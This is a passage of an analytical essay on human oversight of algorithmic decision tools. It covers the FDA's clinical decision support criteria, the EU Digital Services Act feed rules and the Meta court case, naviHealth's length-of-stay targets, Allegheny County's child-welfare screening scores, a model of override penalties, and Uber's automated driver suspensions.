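Miller concedes that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people may prefer to do less work even if they decide worse. He replies that a system can reduce the effort by showing only the likely hypotheses and putting the most important evidence first. That may not satisfy an employer if decisions take two-thirds longer with no gain in accuracy, as they did in the word puzzles.

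Some research suggests combining the two approaches. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares recommendations with continuous support, which helps people through the stages of a decision, and reports that combining them led to faster decisions. Information alone may be useful even in emergencies, where Miller's argument seems to favour recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which used simulated medical emergencies, participants ranked an AI summary of the patient's information as more effective than no AI support, whether or not a recommendation followed. They noted that the recommendations often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

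People who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence. Miller replies that evidence about people's own hypotheses fits the way they already think. The house-price explanations give his view some support, although having to explain an answer may itself have made people pay more attention to the evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that a doctor can't ask about a disease she never thinks of. Miller suggests showing her a set of likely options, which a prediction set could provide. Alternatively, she could select the findings she considers important and see which diagnoses they support. He also suggests having the system intervene when its prediction strongly contradicts her choice. This would bring back something close to a recommendation, but only when she seems most likely to need one.

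The evidence can also be wrong, as it was for the expensive house that everyone called medium. If a language model writes the evidence, it may invent some of it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system by Ermellino and colleagues in which a language model generates the points for and against in conversation. The paper proposes letting users correct such evidence. In its design, each finding and hypothesis starts with a weight between 0 and 1, which the program raises or lowers according to the arguments that support or attack it. In an invented pneumonia case, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who thinks the program has overrated the patient's cough can lower the cough's weight, or add a missing finding, and see whether the order changes.

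This would let the doctor contest the evidence as well as the conclusion, if she notices the mistake. But the program now ranks the options, which usually puts one first. Yin and colleagues say the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. The same could be said of Bluster's advice. Miller also warned in 2023 that even showing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested their design with users.

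## Two laws that require reasons and options, for clinical software and for social-media feeds

A company that builds diagnostic software can design it like Bluster, with one firm recommendation, or like Prudence, with evidence about each option. In the United States, that choice can determine whether the company has to satisfy a medical regulator. A European Union law requires social-media platforms to explain how they rank the posts in a feed, and the largest platforms must also offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user.

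### The four criteria of the Cures Act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has long treated software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a device. Some devices need the agency's clearance or approval before anyone can sell them. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists the four criteria a product must meet:

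1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

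Under the Act, a developer can sell software that gives no reasons, but has to follow the rules for devices. Some products have to follow those rules even if they give excellent reasons. The rash model and EvaSKan, the tool for skin lesions, would fail Criterion 1 because they analyse photographs. MYCIN worked from answers that a doctor typed in and would probably have passed that criterion. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails Criterion 3.

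### What a clinician must be able to review

Criterion 4 is the Act's requirement for explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians, in plain language:

- who should use the software, and for which patients
- which medical information it needs, and how to obtain it
- how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
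- relevant facts about the patient in question, and any data that are missing or look wrong.

Most of this information is the same for every patient, so developers can put it in the product's labelling. It can still help with a particular case. For example, a doctor treating an 82-year-old can discount a recommendation if the developers tested the software only on people under 75. But the doctor needs the patient-specific information to notice that the program had no recent blood result.

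Two of the FDA's examples show how a product can fail. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing which facts it took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the result. The other ranks treatments for depression but gives doctors neither the full reports of the studies behind the ranking nor a way to tell which studies best match the patient. Both programs offer several options, but this doesn't make up for the missing reasons.

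The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device even if it comes with a full explanation.

Criterion 4 resembles Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets someone verify the answer. However, developers do not always have to show that clinicians can use the information to catch errors. Under the guidance, they may need usability testing in some cases. At the FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, agency official Aneesh Deoras said that the FDA had no specific recommendations on what testing would show that a product meets the criterion.

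### Why a list passed and a single answer failed

The four criteria don't specify how many options a program should display. The FDA introduced that distinction in its September 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces. The FDA interpreted Criterion 3 as covering software that informs a clinician's judgement, but not software that replaces or directs it.

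| Output | Criterion 3 in 2022 |
|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses, tests or treatments | Pass |
| The same list in order of priority | Pass |
| One specific diagnosis or course of treatment | Fail |
| Treatment plan for a specific patient | Fail |
| Probability that the patient has a disease | Fail |

The FDA based this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestion. In an FDA webinar the following month, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Jessica Paulsen explained that someone who sees one specific output is more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information.

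The house-price experiment gives this argument some support because people accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw evidence for every price instead of a recommendation. But that design removed the recommendation, whereas the FDA also accepted ranked lists, and a busy doctor can treat the first item on a list as a single recommendation.

The rule also gave developers a reason to pad their lists. Suppose a program can confidently rule out every diagnosis except shingles. It would fail Criterion 3 if it displayed only shingles, but it might pass if its developer added an improbable second diagnosis. In the experiments on prediction sets, extra options like this could mislead people on easy cases.

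### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. A program that gives one specific recommendation still fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA now "does not intend to enforce" the requirements for devices. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the product is still legally a device. The guidance is not binding, so the agency could return to its earlier policy without a new Act of Congress.

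The FDA also deleted its statement that a single output may make automation bias more likely. It kept its definition of automation bias and its warning that urgency makes the problem worse, but now considers urgency only under Criterion 4. It also loosened its advice on explaining how a program works. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include them. But it added advice to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading clinicians, which may make them more likely to read an explanation.

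The guidance gives no reason for the new policy on single recommendations. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote FDA commissioner Martin Makary saying in a video that this and another revision were intended to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

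Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had pressed for a change, arguing that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the Act. Their case was reasonable, since Criterion 3 covers software "providing recommendations," which can include software that gives only one. But this argument is about what Congress wrote, and doesn't show that the FDA was wrong in 2022 about how clinicians respond to a single answer.

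### One risk calculator under both versions

The first example in the FDA's 2026 policy is a program that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain. A doctor might enter these for a patient and see "ten-year risk: 18%" on the screen.

Under both versions, the program passes Criteria 1 and 2 because a single blood-test result counts as medical information rather than a signal. Under the 2022 guidance, it fails Criterion 3, which explicitly excluded risk scores, so its developer has to follow the rules for devices.

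In 2022, developers could avoid them by building a different kind of program. For example, a program that used a patient's cholesterol levels to list suitable drugs could qualify for the exemption if it also met Criterion 4. The doctor would get options, but not the number that might help her judge whether the patient needed a drug at all.

Under the 2026 guidance, the risk calculator still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if one risk score is the only clinically appropriate output and the doctor can review its basis. The developer therefore needs to explain which inputs the program uses, where the data came from and how well the program performed in studies. If the patient's BNP result is missing, the screen should show that.

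Small changes to the product can bring the rules back:

| Product | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts long-term cardiovascular risk | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Predicts risk in the next 24 hours | Device | Device, because the doctor lacks time to review the basis |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | Device, because of the genetic data |
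| Lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs | Exempt if it meets Criterion 4 | Exempt if it meets Criterion 4 |

At the March briefing, Deoras cautioned that a 24-hour prediction does not always fail Criterion 4. The outcome depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the prediction.

The new policy makes good sense for a risk score. A program that calculates a risk of 18% has no competing answer to offer, and adding "or perhaps 25%" would not give the doctor a useful choice. (A range would show how uncertain the estimate was, but that is a different kind of information.)

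The policy is harder to defend for some of the FDA's other examples. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another assigns people with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical spine specialist. In both cases several options exist, and the program is meant to pick the right one. If it wrongly refers a patient to a surgeon when conservative treatment was appropriate, the doctor may see only the referral. So the policy's condition that only one option is appropriate is least likely to hold when the program is wrong, which is when the doctor most needs an alternative.

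Another FDA example, a diagnostic program, comes closer to a solution. The program may list several diagnoses, or only one if the others are "highly improbable". A conformal prediction set can also shrink to one answer, but its designers must choose an error rate. The FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable", so two developers could apply very different standards.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of a feed

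The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation, covers the recommender systems that select and rank what people see on online platforms. Article 27 requires a platform to state the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The platform must identify the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and list any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the platform where the ranking happens.

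Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The usual example of an option without profiling is a feed that shows the newest posts first, but a platform could also rank posts by their popularity among all users.

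Article 27 requires a much more general explanation than Criterion 4 does. Suppose a platform states in its terms that it ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to comment, then by how recent they are. A woman wants to know why a diet video is at the top of her feed. She can learn the rule from the terms, but not which of her past actions made the video rank so highly, so she can't check whether the platform applied the rule correctly.

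The alternative in Article 38 is unusual too. A feed already gives the user hundreds of posts to read or skip, and the Act also lets her choose between ways of ranking them, as if the loan officer could choose a different scoring model. This choice can also solve the problem with the explanation. If the alternative is "newest first", the user can see why a post is at the top and check this against the time on each post.

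### A choice that did not last

The European Commission supervises very large platforms under the Act, but private organisations can also go to court. In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a feed without profiling. The dispute was about how hard that feed was to find, and about the apps returning users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or closed and reopened it.

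The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible for each type of content, and to keep the user's choice in place when they moved around the app or reopened it. The court considered the automatic reset of that choice a dark pattern. The Act prohibits dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive people or interfere with their free choice.

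The ruling concerned Dutch users' right to keep the chronological feed once they had selected it (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Users who never changed the setting could still get the profiled feed by default.

Meta said that it would appeal and that it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*. The court had given Meta two weeks to comply. Meta called this deadline impossible, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted a limited postponement, according to Bits of Freedom (2025).

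The extra time did not lead to a reversal. Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports that the Court of Appeal also found that the reset was a dark pattern, told Meta to make the changes urgently, and doubled the maximum penalty for not complying from 5 million to 10 million euros.

The original ruling came from summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, and covers users in the Netherlands. Courts in other EU countries do not have to follow it, but Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, considers it an important early example of private enforcement that may influence how the Act is interpreted across the EU.

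Suppose a user opens Instagram ten times a day, and switching feeds takes three taps. If the app resets her choice every time, she needs about 11,000 taps a year to avoid the profiled feed, compared with three if the app remembers her choice and none if she accepts the profiled feed. Meta let people refuse that feed without penalty, but the design made them repeat their refusal so often that many would probably give up.

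The reset also distorts any count of how many people want the chronological feed. Suppose 20 of 100 users prefer it, and all 100 open the app ten times a day. If those 20 switch to it on only three of their ten visits, it will appear in 6% of all visits. With a lasting setting, the figure would be 20%. A platform that cited the 6% as evidence that few people care about the option would partly be measuring the effort it had imposed on them. A lasting setting causes a smaller distortion, because some people will try the chronological feed once and stay on it through inertia.

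### What each law counts as a reason and an option

| | US exemption for clinical software | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reasons | The clinician | Anyone who uses the platform |
| What the reasons cover | The program's method, data and tests, and the individual patient | The main criteria for ranking posts |
| What an option is | Another diagnosis, test or treatment | Another way of ranking posts |
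| If the reasons are missing | The software remains a device | The platform breaks the law |

The clinician gets the more useful reasons, because some of them concern her patient's case. But the four criteria give the patient no right to them, even though the program assessed his heart. On a social-media feed, the user is also the decision subject, so the Digital Services Act covers the person affected.

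The Act also gives users a stronger way to disagree, because someone who switches to the chronological feed doesn't have to justify her choice or have it reviewed. The US criteria assume that a clinician will use her own judgement, but they apply to the software, not to her employer. A hospital could buy a program that meets all four criteria and still require clinicians to justify every override in writing.

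Compliance with either law doesn't show that people make better decisions. The Amsterdam courts had to decide whether Meta respected people's choice of feed, not whether those people then read anything more accurate or worthwhile. People would struggle to agree on how to measure that, since one user may want reliable news and another may want to see her cousin's holiday photographs. The best argument for Article 38 may be that people should have this choice whatever they do with it.

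Clinical software has a clearer test, because researchers can count cases of overreliance and underreliance. The experiments in earlier sections are relevant to the FDA's assumptions, but most of the participants were not clinicians, and the results were mixed.

A direct test of the 2022 rule would show some doctors a model's first choice and others a list of options from the same model. If the list reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance as much, the FDA would have a reason to restore the distinction it relaxed in 2026. The test would have to include cases where the model's single "appropriate" answer was wrong, since those are the cases in which a list could protect patients.

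## Care-length predictions and child-welfare scores, where disagreeing can cost the worker

Neither the FDA's criteria nor the Digital Services Act governs how an employer treats workers who disagree with its software. Two American tools show why this matters. One predicts how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital, and the other scores phone calls about children who may be suffering neglect. Trained workers can depart from either tool's prediction, but with each tool some have described pressure not to.

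### A target of one per cent

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of the people it covers are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Several of these insurers hired the company naviHealth to manage post-acute care, the rehabilitation and nursing that patients receive after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of the insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

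naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, compares them with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the tool, follows the patient's progress and can press for more days.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints a 2023 investigation of this arrangement by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet. They obtained internal documents that set a target for case managers to keep patients' combined stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101.

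That leaves very little room. One case manager whom Ross and Herman watched had 27 patients, and the tool had just predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% would allow four or five extra days for the whole group. A trade body for nursing homes told Senate investigators about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous drugs for another 16. Covering those extra days would take more than three times the whole group's allowance, unless other patients left early.

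Chance alone would also make many case managers miss the target. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a case manager would exceed her allowance nearly half the time, however good her judgement. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, where these chance differences would average out. But one of the documents listed it among an individual case manager's performance goals for the year.

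The evidence on how managers used the target comes mostly from former employees. Some said that missing it exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Others said that managers pushed back when staff tried to extend care past the predicted date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case doesn't show that departing from the predictions was enough to get someone fired. Most of the other former employees spoke anonymously.

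UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees an incentive to do so. According to the company, doctors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. It described the target as one of several performance measures and said supervisors would look into the reasons for a miss.

### What the court has and has not decided

In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. The judge threw out several claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract. The case therefore depends on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as the contract said they would.

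In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that a care coordinator (its term for a case manager) may approve further care but may not deny it, and that any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed doctors. If the company is right, a coordinator who thinks the predicted stay is too short can approve more days without a doctor. Yet Lynch and other former case managers told STAT that most of their requests for extra days were denied, if they dared to make them at all. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the written rules may have permitted extensions while the targets discouraged them.

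Staff records could help settle this. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make care recommendations. The plaintiffs will also get documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's data, rules or source code, which the judge did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The order defers the question of whether the tool determined coverage.

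| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth set a 1% target for 2023 | STAT, from internal documents | UnitedHealth disputes how managers used it |
| Staff who missed the target risked discipline | Former employees | UnitedHealth says it judges staff on many factors; the court has ordered it to produce records |
| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it; the court has not ruled |
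| Denials of post-acute claims more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and the tool | A Senate subcommittee's staff report, cited by the court | A finding about the rate, which doesn't show that the tool caused the rise or that the denials were wrong |

People also often say that the tool has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the industry, traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those 18 reversals are evidence of real mistakes, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to the other 9,980 denials.

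A trial is at least a year away. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may move, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, invited both sides to propose new ones. The court also let the company add a defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) identifies the defence as the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from claiming in court that they overpaid a price filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days after the order. The defence concerns the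 plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for their insurance, and would not settle whether the tool or a doctor ended anyone's care.

### A supervisor's approval in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone phones to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches the family's public records and gives a score from 1 to 20, based on predictions such as the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. The score does not take the caller's allegations into account.

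The worker can investigate a call with a low score. But if the score is above a set threshold, the county investigates by default, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. It is deliberately harder to disagree with a high score than a low one, because failing to investigate could leave a child in danger. But an investigation can also frighten a family, and it adds another entry to the records.

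A software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw some scores that were higher or lower than they should have been. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct score for each call. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but workers were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

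This is better evidence than most of the experiments in earlier sections, because the workers were professionals making real decisions and did not know that anyone would check the scores. They were also unusually well placed to catch this fault, since they could look up much of the family's history themselves. A long record of earlier reports beside a low score gave them a reason to doubt the score. The study can't show whether workers would notice that a correctly calculated score was a poor guide to a particular child's safety, because it counted a score as right if it was the one the tool should have produced.

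Kawakami and colleagues later watched and interviewed the county's call workers and supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Workers described using details the tool lacked, such as the allegation itself and the caller's possible motives. They also felt that the score's two-year horizon didn't match their own task, which was to judge whether the child was safe now. Some felt pressure to agree with the tool, or at least not to disagree with it too often.

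These findings are compatible with those from 2020. Workers may override the scores they are surest are wrong and let doubtful ones pass, and a study of actual overrides would miss the ones they decided against. Interviews can't measure how many there were either, but they do suggest that requiring approval for one call can make workers worry about their overall record.

### Why a penalty wastes what the worker knows

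McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this worry mathematically. In their model, a worker sees an algorithm's recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. A judge, for example, can jail a defendant or release him. The algorithm was trained on a large database, and the judge has heard the defendant answer questions, so each has information the other lacks.

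The organisation loses if the decision is wrong. The worker loses the same amount, plus a penalty if the wrong decision went against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation dependence, because the worker's preferences depend on the advice as well as the outcome.

Suppose that any error costs 1, and that an error made against the advice costs the worker 2 more. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, given everything she knows. Her expected losses are

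following the advice: q × 1

overriding it: (1 − q) × (1 + 2)

If q is the probability the worker assigns to the advice being wrong, her expected loss is q if she follows it and 3(1 − q) if she overrides it, because the penalty triples the loss from overriding correct advice. The two losses are equal when q = 3/4, so she should override only if she is at least 75% sure that the advice is wrong. Without the penalty, 50% would be enough.

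The county gets avoidable errors when a worker is between 50% and 75% sure that the score is misleading. Suppose she is 60% sure on each of 100 calls, and is right 60% of the time. If she overrides the score on all of them, she makes 40 errors, and if she follows it, 60. The county would prefer her to override. But an error after an override carries three times the penalty for her, so her total penalty would be 120 (40 × 3) for overriding and only 60 for following. She therefore follows the score, and the county gets 20 extra errors. Its record is also misleading, because her 100 agreements look like endorsements of the tool.

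How much this matters overall depends on what the worker and the algorithm each know. In one of the paper's examples, each sees a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action if its own number is above one half. With the costs above, a worker without advice is wrong 25% of the time. Advice with no penalty cuts this to 12.5%, and adding a penalty of 2 for errors made against either recommendation raises it to 15.6%. The penalty removes a quarter of the benefit of advice, but the worker still does much better than with no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings a recommendation that comes with a penalty is worse than no recommendation.

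In their model, someone who is certain that the advice is wrong can always override it, because she expects no error and so no penalty. A target like naviHealth's is harsher. An extra day counts against the case manager whether or not the patient needed it, so she is penalized for right overrides as well as wrong ones. If every override carries a penalty equal to k errors, the threshold becomes (1 + k)/2. A penalty of half an error raises the threshold to 75%, as the penalty in the example does. With a penalty of one error, she has no reason to override even when she is certain the advice is wrong.

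McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing what the algorithm displays. If workers follow one kind of recommendation too readily, designers can have the algorithm show it less often. They can also have it display "don't know" when its predictions are least certain, so that the worker has no default to depart from and can use her own information freely. This could help a county that cannot persuade its workers that overrides are safe, but it would not help a case manager whose target is calculated from the prediction in every case.

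The model assumes that people judge their own chances of error correctly, though many don't. It also allows the penalty to arise without any threat from an employer, because people tend to mind a loss more when it follows a departure from a reference point, and a recommendation can become that point. People might therefore remain reluctant to override recommendations even if an organisation stopped disciplining them for it.

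### The case for some friction

An organisation may have good reasons to make overrides harder. STAT also reported that nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need. A case manager who extended every stay on request would have let these practices continue. One former case manager supported using the algorithm because patients usually want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there.

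Friction can also reduce underreliance. As with the loan officer, it improves accuracy if most of the overrides it stops are wrong. But a worker who is 90% sure and right only 30% of the time would still override, because her confidence is above the 75% threshold. A penalty on errors would stop her only if she learned from experience to doubt herself.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues calculated that if Allegheny County had followed the tool alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. By overriding the tool in some cases, workers reduced the gap to 9 points. This is a good argument for leaving them room to disagree, though a smaller gap doesn't show that they chose the right families to investigate.

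Asking for a written reason, as ONCOCIN did when doctors changed a dose, is a mild form of friction. The best evidence that this can improve decisions comes from a trial without AI. Meeker and colleagues studied 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). In some practices, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't call for one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing there fell from 23.2% of such visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the request for reasons accounts for about seven percentage points of the drop.

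Other practices in the trial had software that suggested alternatives to the antibiotic. Prescribing fell there too, but not clearly by more than in the control group. Written reasons may have worked better because a colleague could read them, whereas nobody would know that a doctor had ignored the suggested alternatives.

The request for reasons worked in a field where guidelines already established that the prescriptions were inappropriate. Nearly all the decisions it targeted were wrong, so it didn't matter much if it discouraged doctors from making them. A nursing-home prediction doesn't establish that overriding it would be wrong for an individual patient. If the county or naviHealth asked for reasons only when staff disagreed, it would discourage good overrides along with bad ones, and we can't tell from the trial in what proportion.

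In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. They were accountable for how well they did, not for how often they disagreed with the aid. An employer could similarly make accountability fairer by asking workers for a short reason on a random sample of cases, including those in which they agreed with the recommendation.

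How much a short note deters a worker from overriding a recommendation depends on her stake in the result. If the burden of writing the note is 0.02 to her and the harm from an error is 1, she needs to be 51% sure that the recommendation is wrong, rather than 50%, before she overrides it. But a case manager may have as little to lose from a wrongly shortened stay as the loan officer has from a wrong refusal, and then the same note may deter her from overriding, whatever she knows about the patient.

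### Laws that protect the override

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives some legal backing to a right to override AI recommendations. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have since delayed both duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

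So the loan officer should have a working override by the end of 2027 if her bank is in the EU. But neither article expressly stops the bank from counting her overrides in her yearly review. She could argue that her authority isn't real if she is punished for using it. That seems a reasonable reading of Article 26, though a court would have to accept it.

American rules for health insurers mostly protect the patient's right to a human decision. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide whether care is necessary based on the patient's individual circumstances. The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate post-acute care services". California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for the insurers it covers by barring AI from denying or delaying care on grounds of medical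 necessity and requiring a licensed professional to decide. A case manager could cite such rules when she asks for more days, but they don't cover what her employer may do to her for asking.

An older California law comes closer to doing that. Section 2056 of the state's Business and Professions Code protects doctors from retaliation for advocating medically appropriate care, including by protesting a policy they reasonably believe prevents it. Section 510 gives other licensed health practitioners similar protection. A nurse or therapist in Lynch's position might be able to use Section 510, but a call worker in child welfare generally could not.

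The protection applies if the employer penalised someone "principally" for speaking up, which can be hard to prove. Lynch had missed paperwork deadlines as well as her length-of-stay target, and said she fell behind because she had so many patients each day. A target based on totals makes the employer's motive even harder to prove, because the employer never has to object to any particular override.

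## Uber's suspended drivers and the design of a way to object

At naviHealth and in Allegheny County, a worker who doubted the software could speak up for the patient or the family. Some drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber had no such worker to speak up for them. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software suspended drivers by itself between 2018 and 2022 when it flagged them for possible fraud or when passengers rated them too low. In August 2026 the authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros.

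The software's output had no user to accept or reject it, so it was no longer a recommendation. Drivers could object only after they had lost their income.

### What the authority found

The case began in France, where 171 drivers took their complaints to a human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. In 2020 the Ligue filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

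National authorities in the EU work together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found two violations of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 22, and it had not told drivers enough about those decisions, as Article 13 requires. The EDPB dates the incidents to 2018–2022 and adds that Uber has stopped the violations. (Some press accounts, such as Biçer (2026), start the period in 2020.)

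CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the decisions that counted as automated: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them.

Uber disputes part of this. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) describes the case as software firing drivers, but that description fits only the permanent removals, which Uber denies automating.

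Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers it suspended for suspected fraud and those it deactivated in the other years, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, overstates the amount per affected driver.

The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts at about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros here, so Uber's fine was a little under half the maximum. A fine this large can deter a very large company, but because the fine depends on turnover, a small platform could suspend just as many drivers and pay far less.

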